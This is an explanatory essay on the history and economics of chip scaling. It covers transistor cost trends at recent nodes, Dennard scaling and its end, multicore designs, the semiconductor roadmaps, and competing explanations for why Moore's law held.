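Meanwhile, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which design chips but pay a contract manufacturer, or foundry, to make them, said publicly that their costs were no longer falling as they used to. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre generation and waited five years before moving their graphics chips to a newer process. In 2015 Samsung's head of foundry marketing said that a transistor at 14 nanometres cost more than before and that the cost would keep rising.

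Intel and its rivals could both have been telling the truth, because they made different numbers of each chip. A factory prints a design using a set of masks, which are stencils that carry the pattern. A set cost $450,000 to $700,000 at the 130-nanometre node in 2001 and an estimated $10 million to $18 million at 14 nanometres. Spread over 5,000 wafers, the newer masks add $2,000 to $3,600 to the cost of each wafer. Over 500 wafers they add $20,000 to $36,000, far more than the $6,000 to $10,000 that Flamm estimates for processing a wafer at that node. The cost of designing an advanced chip also rose, from under $30 million at 90 nanometres to $270 million at 16 or 14 nanometres. Fixed costs were again as large a problem as the package had been in 1965, but now a company could reduce them per transistor only by selling more copies of the chip, not by putting more transistors on it.

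### Is a transistor still getting cheaper?

More recent evidence mostly concerns TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes many of the most advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports two analyses concluding that the cost per transistor stopped falling at the 28-nanometre node, which TSMC brought into mass production in 2012. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops three-dimensional chips, argued this in 2014. Milind Shah of Google later found that the cost of 100 million gates, the small circuits that perform logic, had not fallen since that node. Previously, each generation had cut the cost per transistor by about 30%.

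Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, dates the break later. He estimates that cost per transistor was nearly flat for several generations and began to rise only after TSMC's 3-nanometre processes. In his model, a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make at the 5-nanometre node and about $11 at A16, TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process. The model is proprietary, and his range for A16 runs from the high single digits to the low teens of dollars, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the amount. The model is also of very large chips, which are more likely to have faults than small ones, so the rise might be smaller for a phone chip.

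Some of the rise comes from equipment. Bajarin estimates that the capacity to make 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5 nanometres and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at 2 nanometres and A16, partly because the newest transistor designs make much of the older machinery useless. He argues that makers of AI chips pay anyway because they now judge a chip by the work it does per watt and the revenue it can earn.

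The case for continued decline rests mainly on the price of TSMC's 2-nanometre wafers, on which reports disagree. Design & Reuse, a trade site, puts a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000 and expects a 2-nanometre one to cost over 50 per cent more. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, cites a Taiwanese newspaper for a price of $30,000, a 66 per cent rise. PhoneArena reports a rise of only 10 to 20 per cent, to between $22,000 and $24,000.

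A transistor gets cheaper if density rises faster than the price of the wafer. Live in the Future (2026), a website that has compiled its own cost curve, puts the gain in density from 3 to 2 nanometres at 15 to 23 per cent. The website is a weaker source than the others, but the gain it reports is small enough that the wafer price determines whether transistors get cheaper. The table divides each reported price rise by the gain in density, assuming equal yields.

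| Reported rise in wafer price | Cost per transistor if density rises 15% | Cost per transistor if density rises 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 66% (Sims) | +44% | +35% |
| 50% (Design & Reuse) | +30% | +22% |
| 20% (PhoneArena, upper figure) | +4% | −2% |
| 10% (PhoneArena, lower figure) | −4% | −11% |

The consultancy Simon-Kucher uses the 50 per cent figure to conclude that smaller transistors are no longer cheaper at 2 nanometres. The conclusion follows if the figure is right, but TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, and each of these reports relies on people who talked to a journalist. Part of any price increase may also be profit rather than higher manufacturing costs, since Simon-Kucher counts only three manufacturers at the leading edge in 2026, down from a dozen in 2000. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* cites reports that TSMC is considering charging up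 to $45,000 for an A16 wafer, compared with less than $5,000 for a wafer ten years earlier.

The dispute is therefore about whether the cost of a transistor is falling slowly, staying flat or rising. Even the most favourable figure in the table is a fall of 11 per cent per generation, compared with about 30 per cent under the old pattern.

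## Why did more transistors also mean faster computers, and when did that stop?

Falling costs gave buyers more transistors for their money with each generation of chips. Computer speed rose along with transistor count for about three decades because smaller transistors switched faster and used less power.

In 1965, when it was far from obvious that anyone could cool tens of thousands of components on one piece of silicon, Moore remarked that shrinking circuits makes them faster at no extra power per unit of area. He reasoned that a circuit needs power mainly to drive its wires and capacitances (a capacitance is the amount of charge it takes to raise a voltage by one volt), and that a circuit confined to a small area has little capacitance to drive. He gave no formula, but engineers at IBM published one in 1974.

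### Dividing everything by k

In 1970 IBM wanted a memory that cost about a thousandth as much per bit as its main memory. According to Critchlow's *MOSFET Scaling* (1999), his department at IBM chose to shrink a transistor it already understood by a factor of five, instead of designing a small one from scratch. Two of his engineers, Robert Dennard and Fritz Gaensslen, worked out the consequences within a few days.

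In a MOS transistor, a voltage on the gate draws charge into a thin strip of silicon underneath, called the channel, and current flows along the channel. A layer of insulator separates the gate from the silicon. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) divided every dimension of such a transistor, including the thickness of the insulator, by the same number, k. It also divided every voltage by k, and multiplied by k the concentration of the impurities added to the silicon to control how it conducts.

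An electric field is a voltage divided by a distance, so dividing both by k leaves the field unchanged. Charges therefore move through the small transistor as fast as through the large one, and the insulator is under no extra strain. To switch the next transistor, a current I has to deliver a charge of C × V, which takes CV/I seconds.

| Quantity | Reason for the change | Factor | For k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
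| Current, I | same flow per unit of width, through a channel k times narrower | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Capacitance, C | area falls by k², but the insulator is k times thinner | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Delay, CV/I | (1/k × 1/k) ÷ 1/k | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor, VI | 1/k × 1/k | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Transistors per unit of area | each takes up 1/k² of the area | k² | 1.96 |
| Power per unit of area | k² × 1/k² | 1 | 1 |

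The last row is the important one. According to the US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), k has typically been 1.4 per generation. With each generation, a chip of the same size therefore holds twice as many transistors, each switches 1.4 times as fast, and the whole chip uses the same power. Together, the transistors can switch about 2.7 times (1.4³) as often each second without producing more heat.

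Under these conditions, if the chip's area stays the same, the transistor count rises by k² and transistor speed by k. Speed therefore grows with the square root of the count, so quadrupling the count doubles the speed. Adding transistors by enlarging the chip doesn't bring this speedup, which comes only from shrinking them.

The IBM group tested the rule with k = 5. They built one set of transistors with insulators 100 nanometres thick and another with insulators 20 nanometres thick, then plotted the small transistors' current against voltage with both scales reduced by a factor of five. The curves nearly coincided. Dennard and colleagues thought the close match in current was partly luck, since they could not measure the channel's length exactly, and more accurate measurements suggested that charges moved about 10 per cent less easily in the small devices. Dennard recalled that when he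 presented the work in 1972, people in the audience laughed at the idea of a 20-nanometre insulator, because many engineers thought 100 nanometres was near the practical limit. Critchlow reports that by the late 1990s companies were developing chips with insulators of about 4 nanometres.

The 1974 paper also showed that wires, unlike transistors, don't get faster as they shrink. Dividing a wire's length, width and thickness by k makes its cross-section k² times smaller but its length only k times shorter, so its resistance rises by a factor of k. Its capacitance falls by the same factor, so a signal takes as long to cross the smaller wire as the original. Since the transistors have become k times faster, the wires are k times slower by comparison. Dennard and colleagues considered this minor for the chips of their day but significant once line widths reached about a micrometre.

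### Speed and count before 2005

From the mid-1970s to the late 1980s, chip makers did not follow the rule. They kept the supply voltage at 5 volts, mostly so that new chips would work alongside older ones. Shrinking a transistor at a fixed voltage strengthens the electric field inside it. Critchlow calculates that, in the ideal case, the circuit gets faster by a factor of k² instead of k, but its power per unit of area rises by a factor of k³. Real gains in speed were smaller because charges stop accelerating in a strong enough field.

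The industry could do this for a while because it moved to complementary MOS (CMOS) circuits, in which current flows almost only while a transistor is switching. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues estimate in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the move cut a processor's power roughly tenfold, which allowed four generations of chips to stay at 5 volts. In the mid-1990s, voltage began to fall in proportion to line width, at about 10 volts per micrometre.

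Even then, clock frequency (the number of steps a processor takes each second) rose faster than the rule allowed, roughly doubling with each generation instead of rising 1.4-fold. Much of the extra came from pipelining, which splits the handling of each instruction into shorter stages, as on an assembly line. Shorter stages let the clock run faster even if the transistors are no faster. Engineers can separate the two effects by measuring each clock cycle in multiples of the delay of a simple standard circuit. According to the National Research Council, a cycle lasted 60 to 90 of these delays at the end of the 1980s and 12 to 25 in 2003–2004. If faster transistors had been the only cause, that number would not have changed.

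In Critchlow's figures for leading processors, transistors per chip rose about 1,600-fold over 25 years and clock frequency rose about 3,000-fold. If shrinking had supplied all of the extra transistors, k would have been 40, and the 1974 rule would have given a clock 40 times as fast. Critchlow attributes a factor of about 100 to faster transistors, more than the rule gives, partly because makers had let the electric fields get stronger. The remaining factor of about 30 came from better circuits and designs. The rising transistor count was a good sign that speed was rising, but a speed forecast calculated from it would have been far too low.

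Intel's 486 processor is a cleaner example, because its transistor count did not change as it got faster. The first model, from 1989, carried out 20 million instructions per second. A 1990 version carried out 27 million, and a 1991 version carried out 41 million. All three had about 1.2 million transistors, or 1,180,235 according to the caption on an Intel photograph held by the Computer History Museum. WikiChip, an online chip encyclopedia, lists a clock speed of 25 megahertz for the 1989 model and 50 megahertz for the 1991 model. Both models therefore completed about 0.8 instructions per clock cycle, so the faster clock explains the whole gain.

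The faster 486 used more power, 4 watts compared with 2.75, even though both versions ran at 5 volts. The power a circuit uses for switching is

P = C × V² × f

where f is the frequency. Doubling f alone should have doubled the power to 5.5 watts. WikiChip lists two line widths for these chips, 1 micrometre and 0.8. If the faster model had the finer lines, its capacitance would have been about a fifth lower and its power about 4.4 watts, fairly close to the real figure. So Intel probably did shrink the transistors, but used the shrink to make the same design faster instead of adding more transistors to it. Anyone who followed only the count would have recorded no progress between 1989 and 1991.

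A processor that used about 3 watts could use far more power before heat became a problem. The practical limit for cooling a processor with air is about 130 watts, according to the National Research Council, and even that takes a huge metal heat sink and a fan. Designers used this margin to make processors faster. In a comparison the council cites, which removes the effect of better manufacturing, the Pentium 4 of the early 2000s was about six times as fast as the 486 and used 23 times the power. Designers could keep gaining speed this way only until processors reached the cooling limit, however quickly transistors improved.

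### Why the voltage stopped falling

Dennard's rule requires every voltage to fall, including the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which a transistor turns on. Some current leaks through a transistor even below its threshold, because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the barrier that keeps the transistor off. A lower threshold means a lower barrier, so more electrons get across.

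The spread in the electrons' energies depends on temperature, not on the size of the transistor, and is equivalent to about 26 millivolts at room temperature. As a result, leakage rises exponentially as the threshold voltage falls, about tenfold for every 100 millivolts by the National Research Council's estimate.

Threshold voltages used to be around 800 millivolts, which kept leakage too small to matter. Lowering the threshold by a factor of 1.4, to about 570 millivolts, increases leakage roughly 200-fold, which was still harmless because the starting amount was so small. Four such reductions bring the threshold to about 210 millivolts and increase leakage about 800,000-fold. Leakage began to constrain designs at around the 130-nanometre generation, and at 90 nanometres it affected the power of the whole chip. After that, thresholds fell much more slowly.

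Lowering the supply voltage while leaving the threshold alone makes a transistor slower, because the current through it depends on the gap between the two. With a supply of 1.2 volts and a threshold of 0.3, the gap is 0.9 volts. Dividing only the supply by 1.4 reduces the gap to 0.56. Horowitz and colleagues describe the remaining choice as a trade of energy against performance. Designers now set both voltages to use the least energy at the speed they want, and at that point leakage comes to about 30 per cent of the power that goes into switching. They accept this leakage because a chip that leaked less would need a higher supply voltage to run as fast and would use more power overall.

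Dennard and colleagues had already written in 1974 that a transistor's behaviour below its threshold was one thing that did not scale. They noted that dividing the temperature by k as well would fix the rule in theory. For k = 1.4, that means cooling the chip from room temperature to roughly −60 °C, then cooling it by the same factor again for the next generation. They rejected the idea because cold silicon conducts differently, which would upset the rest of the calculation. The National Research Council adds that the drawbacks of refrigeration usually outweigh its benefits, though it allows that chilled machines might be worthwhile in very large computing centres.

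### What a fixed voltage does to the arithmetic

The power that each unit of area uses for switching is the number of circuits there, multiplied by the C × V² × f of each. The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) writes out the factors for one generation under the old rule:

k² × (1/k) × (1/k)² × k = 1

Power per unit of area is proportional to the number of circuits in that area times the capacitance of each circuit, voltage squared and frequency. If each generation shrinks transistor dimensions by a factor of k but voltage stays fixed, these change by factors of k², 1/k, 1 and k, so power per unit of area grows by k². At k = 1.4, it doubles with every generation. A processor that used 65 watts would reach the 130-watt limit after one generation.

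Designers could still double the number of transistors, but they had to give up something else. The table gives the options for a chip of fixed size at k = 1.4. Its last column is the number of transistors in use times their speed, an upper limit on how much more work the chip can do.

| Voltage | Clock | Transistors in use | Power | Switching per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls by 1.4 (the old rule) | ×1.4 | all | ×1 | ×2.7 |
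| fixed | ×1.4 | all | ×2 | ×2.7 |
| fixed | unchanged | all | ×1.4 | ×2 |
| fixed | ÷1.4 | all | ×1 | ×1.4 |
| fixed | ×1.4 | half | ×1 | ×1.4 |

A chip already at its power limit can use only the options in the last two rows, and each gives 1.4 times the work instead of 2.7 times. The estimate is optimistic because it leaves out leakage.

### More cores instead of faster ones

For 16 years, until the early 2000s, the speed of a single processor on a standard set of programs grew by more than 50 per cent a year. Speed therefore rose more than 650-fold, while a transistor count that doubles every two years rises 256-fold over the same period. At 50 per cent a year, speed doubles about every 20 months, which may be one reason popular accounts of Moore's law came to describe performance as doubling every 18 months.

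Then this growth slowed sharply. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* gives the supply voltage as 5 volts until the early 1990s and 1.2 volts by around 2005, with clock frequencies up to 3 gigahertz. The clock frequency of the fastest single processors had recently been doubling every generation, but in 2009 the industry's roadmap forecast that it would at most double each decade, or grow about 7 per cent a year.

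Adding transistors to one processor was a poor substitute for a faster clock. By Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb among Intel engineers, doubling the hardware improves performance by 50 per cent, according to the National Research Council. While transistors were still getting faster, a new generation of processors could combine that 1.5-fold gain with transistors 1.4 times as fast and roughly double its speed. Without faster transistors, a new generation got only the 1.5-fold gain and used more power to achieve it.

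Makers therefore began to put several complete processors, called cores, on one chip. IBM's POWER5, described in 2004, had two cores, and by 2008 engineers had described a SPARC processor with 16. Using several slower cores can save power because power use rises faster than speed. Across Intel's designs from the 486 to the Pentium 4, power use grew as performance to the power of 1.73, after removing the effect of better manufacturing. At that rate, a core half as fast needs only 30 per cent of the power, so two of them can match the original using 60 per cent of the power.

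Eight cores run a program eight times as fast as one only if it can divide all its work between them. If a fifth of the program has to run in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, eight cores finish it in 0.2 + 0.8/8 = 0.3 of the original time, which is 3.3 times as fast. No number of cores can make it more than five times as fast, so extra transistors add less and less speed. The National Research Council also warned in 2011 that chips with many cores would reach the power limit within a few years, since twice as many cores at the same clock and voltage still use 1.4 times the power.

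The other response was to build hardware for particular tasks. A general processor uses much of its energy to organise the work, and a circuit that does only one kind of calculation can avoid most of that. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that reformulating a problem so that it needs less computation can change the power required by orders of magnitude, more than any other method, and that specialised hardware can improve energy use and speed together. But each improvement applies only to its own kind of problem. Dennard himself worked on the general problem of power efficiency decades after his rule. *Practical Strategies for Power-Efficient Computing Technologies*, which he wrote with Chang, Frank and others, argues that systems whose work can be divided at least modestly well could become eight times as power-efficient without losing performance.

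Meanwhile the transistor count kept rising at much the same rate as before. Tuomi's figure for Intel in 2000 and Samuel Moore's for the growth since 1971 imply that counts rose roughly 800-fold between 2000 and 2020, or one doubling every 25 months. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law needed Dennard scaling, because otherwise the heat from ever more transistors would eventually melt the chip. That is right for a chip on which all the transistors switch at ever higher speeds, but designers limited the heat by holding back the clock and leaving parts of the chip idle.

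So transistor count tracked speed only while voltage fell along with transistor size, and a graph of transistor counts does not show when that stopped. People who knew the physics could see the change coming by watching the voltage. A forecaster who knew only the count, and that speed used to rise with its square root, could have started from 3 gigahertz in 2005 and assumed that the count would double every 25 months. That forecast would have put clock speed at about 36 gigahertz in 2020, far above that of any commercial processor.

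## Did the industry make Moore's law true by planning for it?

Transistor counts kept rising after clock speeds levelled off around 2005. By then, chip makers and their suppliers had spent more than a decade publishing a joint schedule for the growth in transistor counts, called the roadmap. Moore's law may therefore have held because the industry planned for it. If so, the steady pace owed more to organisation than to anything special about transistors, and another industry could produce a similar law by choosing a measure and planning around it.

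### Dividing a count into jobs

People in a chip factory work on the transistor count only indirectly, through the chip's area, line width and layout, and these depend on products that separate companies sell. Finer lines need better lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern onto the wafer, and better lithography needs new machines, masks and light-sensitive coatings. Larger chips need cleaner factories, and larger wafers need a new version of almost every machine.

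A machine that prints lines 0.25 micrometres wide will not sell until someone makes a coating that can hold such lines, and the coating will not sell until the machine exists. Neither company wants to spend money without knowing when the other will be ready. A shared date for each line width reduces this problem, even if nobody can enforce it.

*International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) reproduces the targets of the 1992 US roadmap, which Seidel helped write. Some of these targets are shown below.

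| Target | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line width (micrometres) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Bits on a memory chip | 16 million | 64 million | 256 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 16 billion |
| Area of a memory chip (mm²) | 132 | 200 | 320 | 500 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Cost of processing a wafer (per cm²) | $4.00 | $3.90 | $3.80 | $3.70 | $3.60 | $3.50 |

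The plan called for about 1,000 times as many bits on a chip after 15 years. The chip's area would grow 7.6-fold, and lines one-fifth as wide would multiply the density by 25. Together these give a factor of about 190, so designers had to find the remaining factor of 5.4 in better layouts. The plan therefore depended on the kind of cleverness that Moore had thought in 1975 was almost used up.

A planned transistor count also implied a planned price. Multiplying the processing cost by the chip's area and dividing by the number of bits gives a cost per bit that falls by about 29 per cent a year, before allowing for rejected chips and packaging. Flamm put the actual fall in memory prices between 1974 and 1995 at about 30 per cent a year.

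The chip's area also sets a target for cleanliness. In the earlier model of random faults, the share of good chips is e^(−D × A), where D is the density of fatal faults and A is the chip's area. For 60 per cent of chips to be good, D × A must be about 0.51. That allows 0.39 faults per square centimetre on the 1992 chip and only 0.05 on the 2007 chip. Any other fixed yield would require the same 7.6-fold reduction in fault density.

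The planners also divided the processing cost among the steps. Lithography could take 35 per cent, metal wiring and etching 25, cleaning 20, furnaces and implanting impurities 15, and measurement 5. At $4.00 per square centimetre, lithography's share was $1.40, or about $440 for a wafer 200 millimetres across. A company designing a lithography machine could use this figure to judge how much the machine could cost and how many wafers an hour it had to print.

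### Who wrote the roadmaps

American companies began to plan together because Japanese companies were overtaking them. According to *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017), the US industry set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation in 1982 to pay for university research. In 1987, 14 manufacturers founded SEMATECH, a research consortium, and Congress authorised $100 million a year for it for five years. SEMATECH's planners held workshops on separate steps of manufacturing, such as lithography and cleaning.

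In 1991 a government advisory committee brought together nearly 100 people to consider a more ambitious goal. They drew up MicroTech 2000, a plan for a 0.12-micrometre process by 2000, about one generation ahead of the forecasts. Spencer and Seidel recall that people in the industry generally thought the technology could move that fast but doubted that it would be profitable.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, then took over the planning, with Moore as chair of its technology committee. About 200 people from companies, universities and government met for three days in Irving, Texas, in November 1992. Eleven working groups, each covering a field such as lithography or packaging, had already circulated drafts, and at the meeting they checked their targets against one another. The association distributed the results worldwide for free in 1993. Almost 300 people took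 part in the 1994 update.

The 1994 planners assumed that the number of components would quadruple every three years until 2010. Many experts doubted this, but nobody could agree on when or how the trend would slow. The planners therefore kept the assumption, which is partly why the trend became the target.

In 1998 the association invited Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to join, and the national plan became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. According to Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, experts revised it fully every second year, looking 15 years ahead, and coloured each target by how ready the industry was to meet it. White meant that manufacturers had a solution, yellow that they knew of one but had not proved it in production, and red that nobody knew of one. People called a run of red targets the "redbrick wall".

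The colours also corresponded to how the work was divided. Companies were expected to pay for the two nearest generations themselves. Companies, universities and government would share research on the next two, and universities, government laboratories and industry consortia would do most of the research on the most distant one. SEMATECH organised its programmes around the roadmap, and the US government used it to help set research priorities.

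But no person or organisation was responsible for meeting the targets, and the roadmap came with no budget for meeting them. Spencer and Seidel put the cost of the US exercise at about $1 million a year. Kyu compares the roadmap to a neutral consultant who tells a client what it needs and leaves it to decide. The last international edition appeared in 2015, although the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law announced from Silicon Valley* (2026) dates the end of the project to 2016. Its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, published its first report in 2017.

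### Did companies keep to the schedule?

If the roadmap had set the pace, companies should have reached each line width at about the planned time. The table compares the dates in the 1994 roadmap, as Spencer and Seidel give them, with Kyu's dates for microprocessors.

| Planned line width (micrometres) | Planned year | Microprocessor generation | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1995 | 0.35 | March 1995 |
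| 0.25 | 1998 | 0.25 | January 1998 |
| 0.18 | 2001 | 0.18 | October 1999 |
| 0.13 | 2004 | 0.13 | July 2001 |
| 0.10 | 2007 | 0.09 | May 2004 |
| 0.07 | 2010 | 0.065 | January 2006 |

Companies matched the plan twice and then got ahead of it by up to four years. Some of this lead may exist only in the names of the generations, because the planned dates are for memory chips and the names had begun to lose their connection with actual dimensions. But Moore also reported that the pace itself had changed, because once companies recognised that a new generation arrived every three years, they began to move every two years to get ahead of their competitors. Over 12 years, that means six doublings of density instead of four, or a 64-fold rise instead of a 16-fold one.

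Moore offered this as a strong example of how awareness of the trend had driven the industry. It is good evidence that companies watched the trend, and he was in a position to know. It is weaker evidence for a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the forecast was for three-year generations and companies moved faster. Each company could see from a published schedule what its rivals expected to do, and therefore what it had to beat. Khan likewise attributes the acceleration to competition to sell the fastest microprocessor. By July 2001 companies had come close to the line width that MicroTech 2000 had set for 2000, a goal whose economics the industry had doubted.

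The number of components grew more slowly than planned. Kyu notes that it doubled every two years, whereas the target was to quadruple it every three. Over 15 years, that means growing by a factor of about 180 instead of about 1,000. Finer lines alone were not enough to reach the planned number, because the planners had also relied on much larger chips and better layouts.

The planners also kept changing their targets. Kyu compiled the planned area of a memory cell from successive editions.

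| Edition | Planned cell area in 2013 (µm²) | Planned cell area in 2017 (µm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.0061 | 0.0025 |
| 2007 | 0.0061 | 0.0024 |
| 2009 | 0.0038 | 0.0013 |
| 2011 | 0.0031 | 0.0013 |
| 2013 | 0.0047 | 0.0016 |
| 2017 | – | 0.0027 |

After a breakthrough in 2007, the planners set more ambitious targets, and the industry missed them. The 2011 edition of the roadmap scheduled a cell of 0.0025 square micrometres for 2014, but the industry had not quite reached that size by 2017. The roadmap's forecasts could therefore be wrong by a factor of two within six years.

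The roadmap was more useful as a warning. The 2001 edition put the redbrick wall for memory cells at 2013, so researchers knew twelve years in advance that shrinking the existing design would not be enough, and they found a different transistor structure in time. Kyu reports that breakthroughs typically took 12 to 15 years to reach mass production, so a company that began looking only when the old method failed would have been about a decade late. The 2017 edition put the wall only four years away.

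### Belief that the trend would continue

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie discussed Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy in *Knowing Machines* (1996). The idea is that each company expects its rivals to have a new generation by a certain date, so it invests to have one by then too, and the expectation turns out to be correct. Moore agreed, saying that a trend like this "sort of drives itself" once people accept it (quoted in Schaller, *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, 1996). Carver Mead, who popularised the law's name, said that Moore's observation "gave us permission to believe" that progress would continue. Some engineers then did the calculations, and their results persuaded others.

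Belief in Moore's law may also have discouraged work on alternatives to silicon. Khan describes an IBM project, begun in 1967, to build computers from superconducting switches, which were expected to be faster than silicon and use less power. IBM cancelled it in 1983, partly because of technical problems and partly because silicon had improved so much. A new technology had to beat the silicon chips of 15 years later, and anyone who believed in Moore's law would have expected that to be very hard.

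Buyers had expectations as well. Software companies wrote programs that needed faster computers, which gave people a reason to buy the next generation of chips. Software kept up with chips at best, though Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft claimed it had grown faster than Moore's law. By his own figures, which Schaller reports, the Basic programming language grew from 4,000 lines of code in 1975 to about half a million 20 years later, a doubling every 34 months. Microsoft Word grew from 27,000 lines in 1982 to about two million by the mid-1990s, a doubling roughly every 25 months. This growth was probably still enough to keep up demand for chips.

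Belief in Moore's law is unlikely to be the complete explanation, because the trend came first. Component counts were already doubling every year on the chips in Moore's 1965 graph, which Fairchild designed before anyone had announced a law. That evidence is thin, because the graph has few points. But belief also failed to maintain the pace after 1975. Moore expected about five more years of yearly doubling, but the failure of the CCD memories ended it at once.

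The effect of the roadmaps is easier to test than the effect of belief in the law, because the roadmaps have a starting date. Tuomi's figure of 2,250 transistors for Intel's 1971 processor and Kyu's figure of 3.1 million for the 1993 Pentium imply that the count doubled every 25 months in that period, before the roadmaps could have had much effect. From 1993 to a processor with 140 million transistors in 2004, it doubled every 24 months, so there was no visible jump when the planning began. Growth might have slowed without the roadmaps, though, and Kyu concludes that their causal effect on the industry is difficult to demonstrate.

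### Intel's interest in a shared schedule

*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) argues for a narrower explanation, that Moore designed the law to push his engineers, sell Fairchild's and then Intel's chips, and beat other firms. Intel could not keep to the law on its own because it depended on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up the roadmaps to control the direction and timing of other companies' work. Lécuyer credits this strategy with helping Intel to dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

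Moore's role in the planning supports part of this account. He chaired the 1992 workshop and the committee that took over the planning, and Paolo Gargini, another Intel veteran, later led the roadmap group. Suppliers that met the roadmap's dates were also meeting Intel's needs, at their own expense.

The argument is less convincing for the early years. Moore said in a 2005 interview that he didn't think anybody was planning their business around his 1975 forecast. Decisions by Intel's managers also can't explain why memory chips kept improving in the early 1980s, when Japanese companies were ahead. All but one of the American makers of main memory eventually left the business. Lécuyer's explanation fits the 1990s and 2000s best, when Intel led in microprocessors and its executives had a roadmap to manage.

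### Japan and the 64K memory chip

Memory chips are nearly interchangeable, so buyers choose mainly by price. The cost of making each chip falls quickly as output rises, so the first company to sell a new generation can cut its price while latecomers are still paying the high costs of starting up.

American companies introduced the 16K chip, which stored about 16,000 bits, in 1976. For the next generation, the 64K chip, most of them tried out new designs and processes that would also prepare them for the 256K chip, and they ran into problems. Japanese companies improved and enlarged their 16K designs instead, and reached the market almost two years earlier. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up only by redesigning their chips in a hurry, at enormous cost. By 1983 Japanese companies held three-quarters of the world market for main memory.

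Earlier, trouble at a few American companies could have delayed a whole generation of chips, because nobody else could supply enough. Once two groups of competitors were using different methods, either could take advantage of the other's delays. Companies also risked losing ground to competitors if they moved too fast, as the American firms had when they attempted too much at once and lost their lead. This competition is the best explanation for why the pace of memory chips became so regular after the late 1970s.

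Planning contributed less to Japan's success than its reputation suggests. From 1976 to 1980 the government and the main electronics companies spent $288 million on joint laboratories. Khan judges that the companies never really trusted one another, and that the main benefit went to Japanese equipment suppliers. Japan's dependence on foreign equipment fell from 75 per cent in 1977 to 50 per cent in 1980. Like SEMATECH later, the programme did more to improve the equipment that everyone bought than to get rivals to work together.

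Competition explains why companies kept pace with one another, but it alone cannot explain why they doubled the transistor count about every two years rather than every four. If finer lines had been twice as hard to make, the same companies could have raced one another at half the speed. The later slowdown is also ambiguous, since either weaker competition or harder physics would explain it. By 2011, three companies made most of the world's memory, prices had nearly stopped falling, and cells were shrinking more slowly than planned.

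### Learning by making more

The fourth explanation is that nothing unusual was going on. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. In symbols,

c = B × x^(−w)

where c is the cost of one unit, x is the total output so far, and B and w are constants for that product. If output grows exponentially, so that x = e^(gt), the formula becomes

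c = B × e^(−wgt)

which is a steady exponential fall in cost over time. A product that follows Wright's law will therefore look as if it follows Moore's law whenever its output grows at a constant rate.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Wright's law and Moore's law on the costs and output of 62 technologies, many of them industrial chemicals. It fitted six formulas to each technology's data up to a past year, then compared their forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law, taken as steady exponential improvement over time, close behind. The two were hard to tell apart because output tended to grow exponentially.

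Few of these technologies had anything like the chip industry's roadmap, so an exponential trend doesn't require one. That is strong evidence against the idea that planning made the chip trend exponential. The sample probably overstates how fast technologies improve in general, because people tend to keep long cost records for products that succeed. Technologies also improve at very different rates, and the study doesn't explain why chips improved so much faster than most.

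Growth in output may be a large part of the answer. In part of the 1970s the total number of transistors ever made more than doubled each year. If the cost of each transistor fell by 25 to 30 per cent a year, which is Spencer and Seidel's figure for the industry's productivity improvement, then each doubling of cumulative output went with a somewhat smaller fall in cost. The remarkable growth in output came partly from the falling cost, which made it worthwhile to put transistors into more products, so one cannot tell from the data which caused the other.

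### What it cost to keep the pace

Even with learning by doing, the improvements required a growing research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. They calculated this effective number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of chip makers and their equipment suppliers by the wages of highly skilled workers.

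The calculation treats growth as the product of two things:

growth in transistors = research productivity × number of researchers

Growth stayed at about 35 per cent a year, so an 18-fold rise in researchers means an 18-fold fall in what each of them contributed. Over 43 years, that is a decline of nearly 7 per cent a year, or a halving about every ten years. Some of the spending went on things other than density, such as lower power, so the true decline may be smaller. It would have to be far smaller to suggest that the trend continued on its own.

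The steady growth in transistor counts therefore took a steep rise in research effort, and companies needed a reason to pay for it. The roadmap helped each company judge when to spend and what to spend on, and Moore thought that falling behind was "competitively catastrophic". But companies also needed sales to fund the research. According to Moore, the industry's revenue grew a hundredfold between 1968 and the mid-2000s, which let companies hire more researchers every year.

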